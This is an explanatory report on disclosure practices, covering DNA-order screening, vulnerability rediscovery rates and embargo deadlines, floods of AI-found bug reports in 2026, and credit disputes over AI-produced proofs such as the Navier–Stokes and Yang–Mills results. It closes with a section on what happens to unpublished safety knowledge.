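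NTI interviewed organisations that use or are considering managed access and found that it is difficult in practice. Small organisations struggle to pay for hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. An endowment covers these costs for the Microsoft study, but few academic groups could provide one. Most journals and many funders require authors to share data and tools openly, so several interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could restrict. A platform run by the US government might put off foreign researchers, and some scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear of losing funding because of their interests.

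Encryption can reduce the need to vet people by letting companies check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the list. Secure DNA, a project the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database of these sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that this keeps customers' designs private and stops anyone from using the database to find dangerous sequences.

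None of these systems helps if a DNA company doesn't screen its orders. The United States created a framework in 2024 to direct federal research money to companies that do, but Diggans said in 2025 that the government was rewriting it. Researchers and AI company leaders have since asked US lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping, in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The letter also covers equipment for making synthetic DNA, since a laboratory with its own machine doesn't need to order from a company.

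## How often are software flaws found twice, and what do disclosure deadlines do?

Estimates of how often two people find the same software flaw range from under 1% in 90 days to about 22% in a year. The estimates differ mostly because of which flaws the studies counted and who else was looking. They all predate the AI tools of 2026, and maintainers of open-source software now say that several people report the same flaw to them within days. Deadlines for publishing flaws seem to make software companies fix them faster, but do little to help volunteer maintainers who already get more reports than they can check.

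### Rescorla's argument and Ozment's count

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws might do more harm than good. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) explains that Rescorla studied 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and saw little sign that programs were running out of them. Even his most optimistic estimate put the half-life of a flaw at about 2.5 years.

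If the supply of flaws is practically endless and people search at random, an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as a well-meaning researcher. Publishing a patch would then mainly help attackers, since the patch shows them where the flaw is before many users have installed it.

Rescorla inferred, without counting cases, that rediscovery was rare. Ozment counted cases in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 flaws, 14 of which (7.7%) had been found independently by at least two reporters. Ozment checked this by reading the reporters' announcements or writing to them. Microsoft received three separate reports of one flaw in about two months.

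The true rate was probably higher. Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report, and Ozment could only see repeats that arrived before the patch came out, usually within three months. He also doubted that people search for flaws at random. They use similar tools, concentrate on the same sensitive parts of a program, and all look for a new type of flaw once somebody describes it. AI laboratories reach the same result at around the same time for the same kinds of reasons.

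### Duplicate reports in browsers and phones

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious. They looked through the records of four open-source projects for flaws that two different parties had reported before the patch became public. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied a lot:

- 21.9% for Google's Android phone system
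- 14.0% for the Firefox browser
- 10.8% for the Chrome browser
- 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library

The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are poor. For example, two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only one.

These are the revised figures from October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but many of those duplicates came from one person reporting twice or from Google's automatic testing system finding the same flaw again. After checking by hand, they cut the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. They also dropped the suggestion that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the unpatched flaws detected in use each year.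 That calculation applied rediscovery rates for browser and phone flaws to an estimate of the NSA's stock, and nobody outside the government knows how similar those flaws are to the NSA's.

Most repeat reports came quickly. In Chrome, somebody else had reported 6.9% of flaws within a month of the first report, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The increase slows partly because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out, so these figures don't show how often others would find a flaw that stayed secret.

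### A private stock of flaws

Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study. The exploits came from a private research group that they call BUSBY. The flaws had been kept secret and were zero-days, meaning that no public patch existed. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the stock over a typical 90-day period, 5.76% over a year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

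For comparison, three months was long enough for a second party to report 9.5% of the Chrome flaws, about 11 times RAND's share. The two studies counted different things:

BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, while Chrome's database contains any flaws people reported. Private groups also search differently, and automatic testing tends to find different flaws from those an expert finds by reading code. Herr and colleagues counted cases where Google's testing system and an outsider found the same flaw.

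Any two parties could produce a duplicate in the Chrome data, but RAND counted one only when an outsider found one of BUSBY's flaws and made it public. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, objected that this misses the most worrying case, in which a foreign government finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret (The Intercept, 2017).

**The time window.** Herr and colleagues stopped counting when a patch came out, often within weeks. RAND could follow a flaw for years.

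There is very little evidence about the flaws that governments actually stockpile. Herr and colleagues mention that when hackers leaked NSA tools, someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That is 20%, but the sample is only five flaws, and they may not be typical.

### What the rates imply over several years

If outsiders find a constant share $r$ of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share they know after $t$ years is $1-(1-r)^t$.

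| Share found each year | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's one-year figure, rounded down) | 5.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average lifetime) | 13.5% | 35% | 52% |
| 20% (near the Android figure) | 20% | 49% | 67% |

The middle row comes from another part of RAND's report, where Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with suitable records lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. If the rate of discovery is constant, outsiders find about 13.5% of the flaws each year, more than twice the headline figure of 5.7%. The exploits' median life was 5.07 years, whereas at 5.7% a year half of them would last almost 12 years.

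The two calculations use different samples. The lifetime estimate leaves out flaws in abandoned software and flaws that programmers removed without noticing them. The 5.76% is also a median across one-year periods, and the rates varied widely. Still, anyone who quotes 5.7% as the annual risk to a secret flaw is using the RAND figure that makes the risk look smaller.

The constant rate is also a simplification. A quarter of the 127 exploits became public within about a year and a half, so the risk of becoming public was highest early on.

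The risk to a whole stock of flaws can also be high even when the rate of rediscovery per flaw is low. Suppose an agency holds ten flaws, and outsiders' chance of finding each one doesn't depend on whether they find the others. If that chance is 5.7% a year, there is a 44% chance that they find at least one within a year. If it is 20%, the chance of finding at least one is 89%.

Ablon and Bogart don't think a low rate of repeat discovery settles whether governments should keep stocks of undisclosed flaws. A low rate could mean that flaws are very hard to find, which favours keeping them. It could also mean that flaws are so plentiful that repairing one barely hinders an attacker, who will use another, which is close to Rescorla's position. Ozment's analysis of the OpenBSD operating system suggested that its old code was slowly running out of flaws, although later work with more data found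 that this was happening more slowly than he first thought.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure tries to get a flaw repaired before attackers learn of it. A typical case goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software. If many vendors are affected, the finder may go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC in the United States.
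2. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes anything, and the vendor writes and tests a patch.
4. The vendor releases the patch with a public notice that credits the finder.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, either at once or after users have had time to install the patch.

In the 1990s, some researchers began publishing flaws immediately because vendors had been slow to act on their reports. Deadlines were the compromise. CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before publishing, with extensions for difficult repairs. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given them 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor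 gets only seven days.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, product, report date and deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The aim is to help companies that build a vendor's code into their own products, because they often pass on a patch long after the vendor has written it. The announcement is also a feasibility signal, since attackers learn from it that a named product has a flaw worth finding. Google judged that this would not help them much, but that judgement may not hold for long. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

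### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Disclosure deadlines probably make vendors release patches sooner, but the evidence here is about actual publication, which a deadline only threatens. Ozment summarises a 2004 study by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made vendors release patches sooner and made them more likely to release one at all, but also led to more attacks. In the version they published in 2010, disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

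Project Zero's own figures also suggest that deadlines speed up repairs. Vendors took an average of about 80 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline, and vendors may have improved for other reasons. Microsoft, by contrast, took more than two years to repair one flaw in Ozment's data.

The right length for a deadline is harder to determine. In another model by Arora and colleagues, the best deadline is shorter than vendors want, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. Ozment objects that the model doesn't balance that risk against the harm from publishing too early. Cavusoglu and colleagues conclude that no single deadline suits every flaw, since some patches are harder to write and some flaws endanger more people.

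### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that posed an especially hard test for coordinated disclosure. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Both flaws could let a program exploit this to learn secrets from memory it had no permission to read. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the previous decade or more.

The flaws had gone unnoticed for years when Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Other researchers found them independently within months. Teams at Graz University of Technology in Austria and Cyberus Technology in Germany found Meltdown before the year ended, and Paul Kocher and several academic colleagues found Spectre.

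That was probably not a coincidence. Researchers had been publishing on related leaks in processors for some time, and in July 2017 Anders Fogh described his attempt at something close to Meltdown. The attempt failed, but his post showed others a promising place to look.

The companies planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report. Project Zero allowed far more than its usual 90 days because nobody could recall the processors. Operating systems and cloud services had to work around the problem, so many companies had to be told about the flaws before the public.

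One of those operating systems was Linux, whose developers work in public. Late in 2017 they hurried through a large change that separated the system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. The change could slow computers down, and the public explanation seemed too weak to justify that. In late December an AMD engineer posted a small amendment that exempted his company's chips and explained why they didn't need the protection. Outsiders inferred from these clues that Intel's chips had a serious flaw, which The Register reported on January 2. The companies published the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

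The embargo had held for 216 days, even though many people were involved. It ended because the repair revealed the flaw. Secrecy also kept the warning from people who could have used it. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news leaked, and some smaller operating-system projects were told late or not at all. There is no public evidence that criminals used either flaw before January 2018, though such attacks would have been hard to detect.

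### Duplicate reports from AI tools

By spring 2026, anyone could ask an AI system to look for flaws, and many people asked similar systems about the same code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that duplicates had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He warns people who find a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too" (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026). Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, has also seen the same flaw reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

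Nobody seems to have calculated a new rediscovery rate from the maintainers' accounts. The accounts agree with one another, but maintainers who receive few duplicate reports have no reason to speak up. Maintainers also hear only from people who report flaws, so they can't tell how many attackers have found the same ones. Better data may be slow to come. Researchers count duplicates using records from reward programmes, and Google stopped accepting submissions to its programme for open-source flaws on October 1, 2026, because of a surge in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

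The evidence on the volume of reports is firmer. OpenSSL's security team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes four hours, the work has grown from about 36 hours a month to about 280, nearly two full-time jobs.

Better reports haven't solved this. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, stopped paying for reports in February 2026 because so many described flaws that didn't exist. Those reports then largely disappeared, but good ones arrived faster than his team could handle them. Stenberg (2026) says in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that each report takes hours to days to assess and that the better ones take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

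### The backlog and the 90-day deadline

The security company Tuskira tracked the flaws that Anthropic found with its restricted model, Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours. But when Tuskira took its snapshot, about 95% of the flaws had no public notice, and most companies start serious work only after a notice appears.

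Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a working repair inside a large company. Testing the patch alone commonly takes two to six weeks. A 90-day deadline can therefore expire before many users are safe, even if the vendor meets it. Tuskira, which sells security products, based this rough estimate on how the process works, not on timings from a large sample of repairs.

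### Shorter embargoes or longer ones?

Several maintainers want to shorten embargoes or drop them. Tarreau calls embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since somebody else may publish the flaw the next day. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers owed reporters a prompt response because reporters offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now that maintainers and attackers can run the same AI tools, he says, that insight and confidentiality are worth less. Madhavapeddy wants projects to release patches faster.

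Others want more time, like the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI's 2025 policy for flaws it finds in other people's software sets no default disclosure deadline, partly because AI may find more flaws, and more complicated ones, than maintainers can repair on a fixed schedule.

Suppose there is a 50% chance each month that somebody else finds a particular flaw. (The number is invented, but it fits the maintainers' accounts better than RAND's 5.7% a year.) The chance that somebody else finds it during a 90-day embargo is then about 88%. If the vendor releases a patch after two weeks, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw before then is 28%. At RAND's rate, the chance is about 1% even over 90 days, so the vendor can take the time to test the patch properly.

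In this example, a shorter deadline helps only if it leads to faster repair, and a volunteer with 70 reports waiting can't work five times faster because a finder threatens to publish. More capacity to handle reports might help more than a shorter deadline. In July 2026 the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to receive flaw reports and coordinate patches, and at least five industry projects with similar aims appeared within about two months. It's too early to know whether any of them has shortened the queue.

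Maintainers can use duplicate reports to decide what to repair first, because two reports of the same flaw within a week strongly suggest that attackers can find it too. Herr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that, of two equally serious flaws, vendors should first repair the one that others are more likely to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that the value of a report depends on whether an attacker would have used the flaw before another friendly researcher reported it.

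Tarreau's objection applies only to flaws that widely available tools can find. When a company finds a flaw with a model that few others can use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, an embargo can still protect users. That protection ends once a public model can find the same flaw, which may happen before the 90 days are up.

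## How does the race for credit change what is disclosed and when?

The race for credit makes scientists publish finished results quickly and keep unfinished ones to themselves. They can record the date of a discovery without revealing the discovery itself, for example with an anagram or a cryptographic hash. This protects credit, but it doesn't stop a rival who hears a rumour from racing to the same result. In September 2026, a rumour about two mathematicians' unpublished work prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on a famous problem, and within five days OpenAI had gone further than the mathematicians had.

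### The priority rule

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists fight bitterly over who came first, even when no money is at stake. He argued that scientists demand originality from one another and reward it with recognition. Once they publish a result, anyone may use it, so recognition is almost the only property they keep in it.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) why rewarding only the first scientist to publish can also benefit the public. Funders can't easily tell how hard a scientist worked, but they can see who published first. The rule encourages disclosure, because a discoverer who doesn't publish gets nothing. But it also gives scientists a reason to hold back data, methods and half-proved ideas that could help a rival publish the next discovery first.

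The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule in 2003. He argued that giving no credit for second place steers researchers towards the approaches most likely to succeed, which is efficient if a second copy of a discovery is worth little. In later work, he argued that the rule also discourages sharing before publication. All scientists might gain if everyone shared early results, but each gains by withholding their own, so such sharing needs something like a social contract.

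Strevens's assumption that a second discovery of the same result adds little or no value does not hold for dangerous results. A second discovery of a software flaw is useful evidence that attackers can find it too, but the priority rule, which credits only the first finder, gives the second finder little reason to report it.

### What scooped teams lose

Hill and Stein, whose protein data gave the 2.9% estimate of rival teams, also measured the penalty for losing these races. *Scooped!* compares teams that separately worked out the same protein structure. The scooped team was 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and it received 20% fewer citations. The effect on careers was modest. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger penalty, and scientists presumably decide how fast to work based on the penalty they expect.

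In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that proteins that looked more important in advance attracted more teams, and that those teams finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. The pattern was weaker among scientists in large public projects, who had less need to publish first. This suggests that racing lowered the quality, and that the difference wasn't just due to important proteins being harder to study.

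Researchers have more reason to publish early when they are more likely to be scooped. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 5% more valuable, and being scooped would reduce its value by 20%. If the chance of a scoop is 3% a year, or about 0.25% a month, the expected loss from waiting a month is 0.05%, so the author should keep working. If the chance is 50% a month, the expected loss is 10%, and the author should publish immediately. Checks for possible misuse also take time and don't help establish priority, so a race probably shortens them too.

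### Recording a date without publishing

In 1610 Galileo sent out an anagram and later revealed its solution, a Latin sentence saying that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. He had seen its rings without recognising them. Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and wrongly thought that Galileo was announcing two moons of Mars. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

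The French Academy of Sciences offered a more reliable service. A scientist could deposit a sealed note, which the Academy dated and kept unopened until the author asked for it or a long period had passed. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a note on random processes. He died that June. When the Academy opened the note in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated part of the theory that made Kiyosi Itô famous. Doeblin got credit for the work, but nobody could use the note for 60 years. Breit's wartime scheme for American physics papers also preserved dates, but it let selected researchers read the papers.

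A cryptographic hash does the same job without an academy:

1. The team puts its result and its members' names in a file.
2. It adds a random salt of, say, 256 bits.
3. It runs the salt and the file through SHA-256, a public hash function, which returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file would change the hash completely.
4. It posts the 64 characters today in several public places that keep reliable dates.
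5. When it is ready to publish, it releases the file and the salt. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and check that the result matches.

A match between the file's hash and the posted hash shows that the file existed by the date of the post. To cheat, the team would need to find a different file with the same hash, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. Even if it prepared both files before posting, it would need about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

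The hash proves only that the file existed by the time the hash was posted. It can't show that the result is correct or that the team found it independently, since a thief could add his own name to a stolen proof and hash that. It also can't show that the team posted only one hash. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone could post a hash of each set and later reveal only the file with the right answers. This doesn't work for a long proof, because nobody can guess one. The hash is also useless if the team loses the file. Doeblin's text survived his death because the Academy kept the text itself.

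Journals can also reduce what researchers lose by delaying publication. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, if the scooped authors submit within six months of the first paper. A team that delayed a result for safety could therefore still publish in a respected journal after a rival published first. The policy doesn't restore the lost citations, and it can't help a team whose rival is a company racing for publicity.

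### How a rumour started the Navier–Stokes race

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether a smoothly moving fluid can, under these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup. The official problem has four versions. A and B are statements that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D are statements that it can blow up, even if any outside force on the fluid is smooth. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction.

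Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on these questions for about a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who took part in his own time. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain, and they planned to write a more elegant paper before announcing anything.

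| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough |
| August 22 | They have a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
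| September 5 | OpenAI's agents prove blowup for Navier–Stokes |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish just before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes about 12 hours later |

The rumour was wrong. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a compilation of public posts, quotes Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who tried to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could name a source outside the company. Glazer later heard that the original rumour was that Anthropic's Claude had proved two Millennium conjectures true, one of them Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved neither. A sign that a result is feasible evidently doesn't have to be accurate to start a race. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the episode to software security,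 where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company next set its new model to work on all the open Millennium problems and gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents working for 50 hours proved blowup for the Euler equations without outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and passed the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the Navier–Stokes computation cost $6 million to $10 million.

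Counting back 88 hours puts the launch on September 1 or early on September 2. Buckmaster's message of September 3 therefore can't have started OpenAI's effort, though it could have influenced the later stages.

### Who got what from whom?

Both sides agree that rumours of somebody else's success prompted OpenAI to start work. They disagree about whether OpenAI knew which approach the pair was taking. Buckmaster thinks it did, partly because almost nobody else was trying to produce blowup with a smooth force. He told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence, and that it could have been OpenAI's agents that knew. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication.

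The shared approach is weaker evidence than it looks. The official problem permits a smooth force in versions C and D, so any group trying to prove blowup had a reason to consider one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, said its Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. The magazine also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Alpöge's first impression, in a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, was that this proof resembled another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster hadn't published.

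A harder question is whether the pair's use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, contributed to the company's new model. They had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and OpenAI began training the model 13 days after their breakthrough. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data and considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, notes that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default and that personal users can opt out. The public doesn't know which kind of account the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, or what the agents' logs contain.

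A hash posted on August 22 would not have settled any of this, because it would have shown only that Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler proof by then, which OpenAI accepts. It could not have shown whether a later result was based on that proof.

### The talks about credit

OpenAI approached the pair on September 6, believing they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge offered them "all the academic accolades", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company offered to let them publish first, to suggest that they receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof.

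Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck replies that he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for a rival company's employee to be its author. The two men may be describing the same proposal, but under either account Alpöge would have lost credit on the joint Navier–Stokes paper.

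When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he retracted it at once, after Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Buckmaster says Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" proved untrue. OpenAI's account shows that people did much to direct the search, though Bubeck says his team didn't know enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. TNW has not verified either side's account of the private calls and messages.

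OpenAI mainly wanted to show how good its new model was, so it could be generous with academic credit, and it said it would not claim the prize. The priority rule gives little protection against a rival that is not mainly seeking credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their priority for the Euler result but lost the time to write it up properly, and Buckmaster called one of their three papers "AI slop". Hill and Stein found the same loss of quality, in a much milder form, among biologists racing for priority.

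### The mathematicians' response

On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter criticising AI companies. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sign of new understanding, but companies now treat the solution as the goal. They say rushed announcements leave no time to explain the new ideas or cite earlier work properly. A week later, the letter had more than 7,000 signatures.

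Other mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that a group of mathematicians can interpret an AI system's proof as they would a difficult proof by a human. He may well be right about understanding in the long run, but his argument doesn't rebut the complaint about rushing, because a company could take another month to add proper citations and still give mathematicians the same proof.

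The newsletter Understanding AI makes a different objection, that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early result and then sprint to finish first. If everyone behaved as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. Strevens's account of the priority rule predicts the same secrecy once the social contract fails. Some second-hand evidence suggests that this has begun. The blog post *Getting Access* says that some panels at a recent physics workshop were for academics only, because participants feared that people connected to AI companies would take their ideas and exploit them with better models.

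### The October release

By late September OpenAI had helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI said the group would have no say in how fast the company pursued new results. The group published its guidelines about a week later, after hearing from hundreds of mathematicians. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, because, according to the Indian Express, the practice could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else.

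OpenAI declined that request. On October 6 it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from a model it had given about 4,000 problems. It also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Hindustan Times reports that the company said it had otherwise followed the group's advice, and that it insisted on continuing to test internal models to develop better tools.

OpenAI's silence before the release also had drawbacks. Rumours spread that a large batch of proofs was coming, and mathematicians hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could scoop them. They couldn't tell which of their projects were at risk because they didn't know which problems OpenAI had already solved. A list of those problems would have spared some of them the hurry, but it would also have signalled to everyone else with an AI model that AI could solve them.

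Some of the results may have been parallel discoveries. The blogger thezvi quotes someone who says agents running on publicly available models had already solved some of the same problems. He also reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from a cluster without Lean proofs.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. But if OpenAI had withheld the proofs, people would have kept working on problems it had already solved. The advisory group's request would have avoided both outcomes only if every company had followed it.

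### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI treated another result differently. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics. One of the Millennium problems asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it has a rigorous mathematical construction, and that it has a property called the mass gap. On October 26 OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists under David Gross, which kept it from the public.

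The proof was already several weeks old. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company's statement that the model had written it by September 9 and that OpenAI finished turning it into Lean code on October 16. On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee still withheld the written proof, which its members did not claim to fully understand. They released the written proof later, after criticism.

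The committee argued that it had a responsibility to check an unexpected claim before distributing it. The Navier–Stokes proof shows why such a check could be useful. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, so the mistake is unlikely to invalidate the result, but readers had spent a month studying a paper whose argument Lean had not verified.

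OpenAI had already announced the result, which weakens this defence. Its claim circulated for two weeks before outsiders could examine the evidence. The advisory group called for immediate release. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, later argued that the Lean code proved only a weak form of existence that the official problem explicitly excludes. The committee disagrees, but outsiders could not debate this until November. The critic adds that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive written proofs from it, so withholding the original achieved very little by then.

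Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were working on Yang–Mills theory at the same time as OpenAI and posting their work publicly. They said they had their own existence proof, which ran to tens of thousands of unchecked pages. OpenAI could have posted a hash of its proof on September 9, let the committee check the text in private, and announced the result only when everyone could read the proof. The hash would have protected its priority for those two months. Instead, the company got publicity before outside scrutiny. Anthropic did better with its lattice papers, because outsiders reviewed them before it announced the results.

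This secrecy protected no one from misuse, since a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists poses no obvious danger. If a result could help attackers, a committee might be well worth the delay. But a company that announces such a result before the committee has finished shows its rivals that the result is achievable while defenders wait for the details.

### The Olympiad announcements of 2025

AI companies had already disagreed about a much shorter delay in announcing their gold-medal scores at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The organisers reportedly wanted the companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony so that the students would get the attention first.

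OpenAI announced its score on July 19, the day of the ceremony. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the score was 35 out of 42 and that three former Olympiad medallists graded the answers independently. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company had spoken to one organiser, who asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had waited.

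Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it had waited because the organisers wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to receive their acclaim first. The Olympiad's graders had marked DeepMind's answers, and the organisers had given it permission to announce. OpenAI and DeepMind may both have been telling the truth, since the organisers don't seem to have given every company the same written terms. Harmonic, a smaller company that also claimed a gold-medal result, waited until July 28, nine days after OpenAI.

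## What happens to safety knowledge that is not published?

Other people usually learn unpublished safety knowledge late or work it out again at their own expense. It sometimes contains mistakes that outsiders can't catch, and occasionally its owners lose it. The best measurements of the effects of secrecy come from American patents that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for AI, and most of the evidence that AI organisations hold back safety research comes from anonymous sources.

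### Four outcomes

Safety knowledge here means anything that helps people prevent a technology from doing harm, such as a test that detects a dangerous skill or a record of how a safeguard failed. More than one of these outcomes can apply to the same finding.

| Outcome | How it happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | People who would have built on the result have to wait | Secret American patents, 1940–1945 |
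| Duplicated at a cost | Another group does the same work again | Differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders worked out about 16 years after IBM |
| Left unchecked | Outsiders can't look for mistakes | OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, in the two weeks after its announcement |
| Lost | The few people who know leave, and their records are poor | Fogbank, a material in nuclear warheads |

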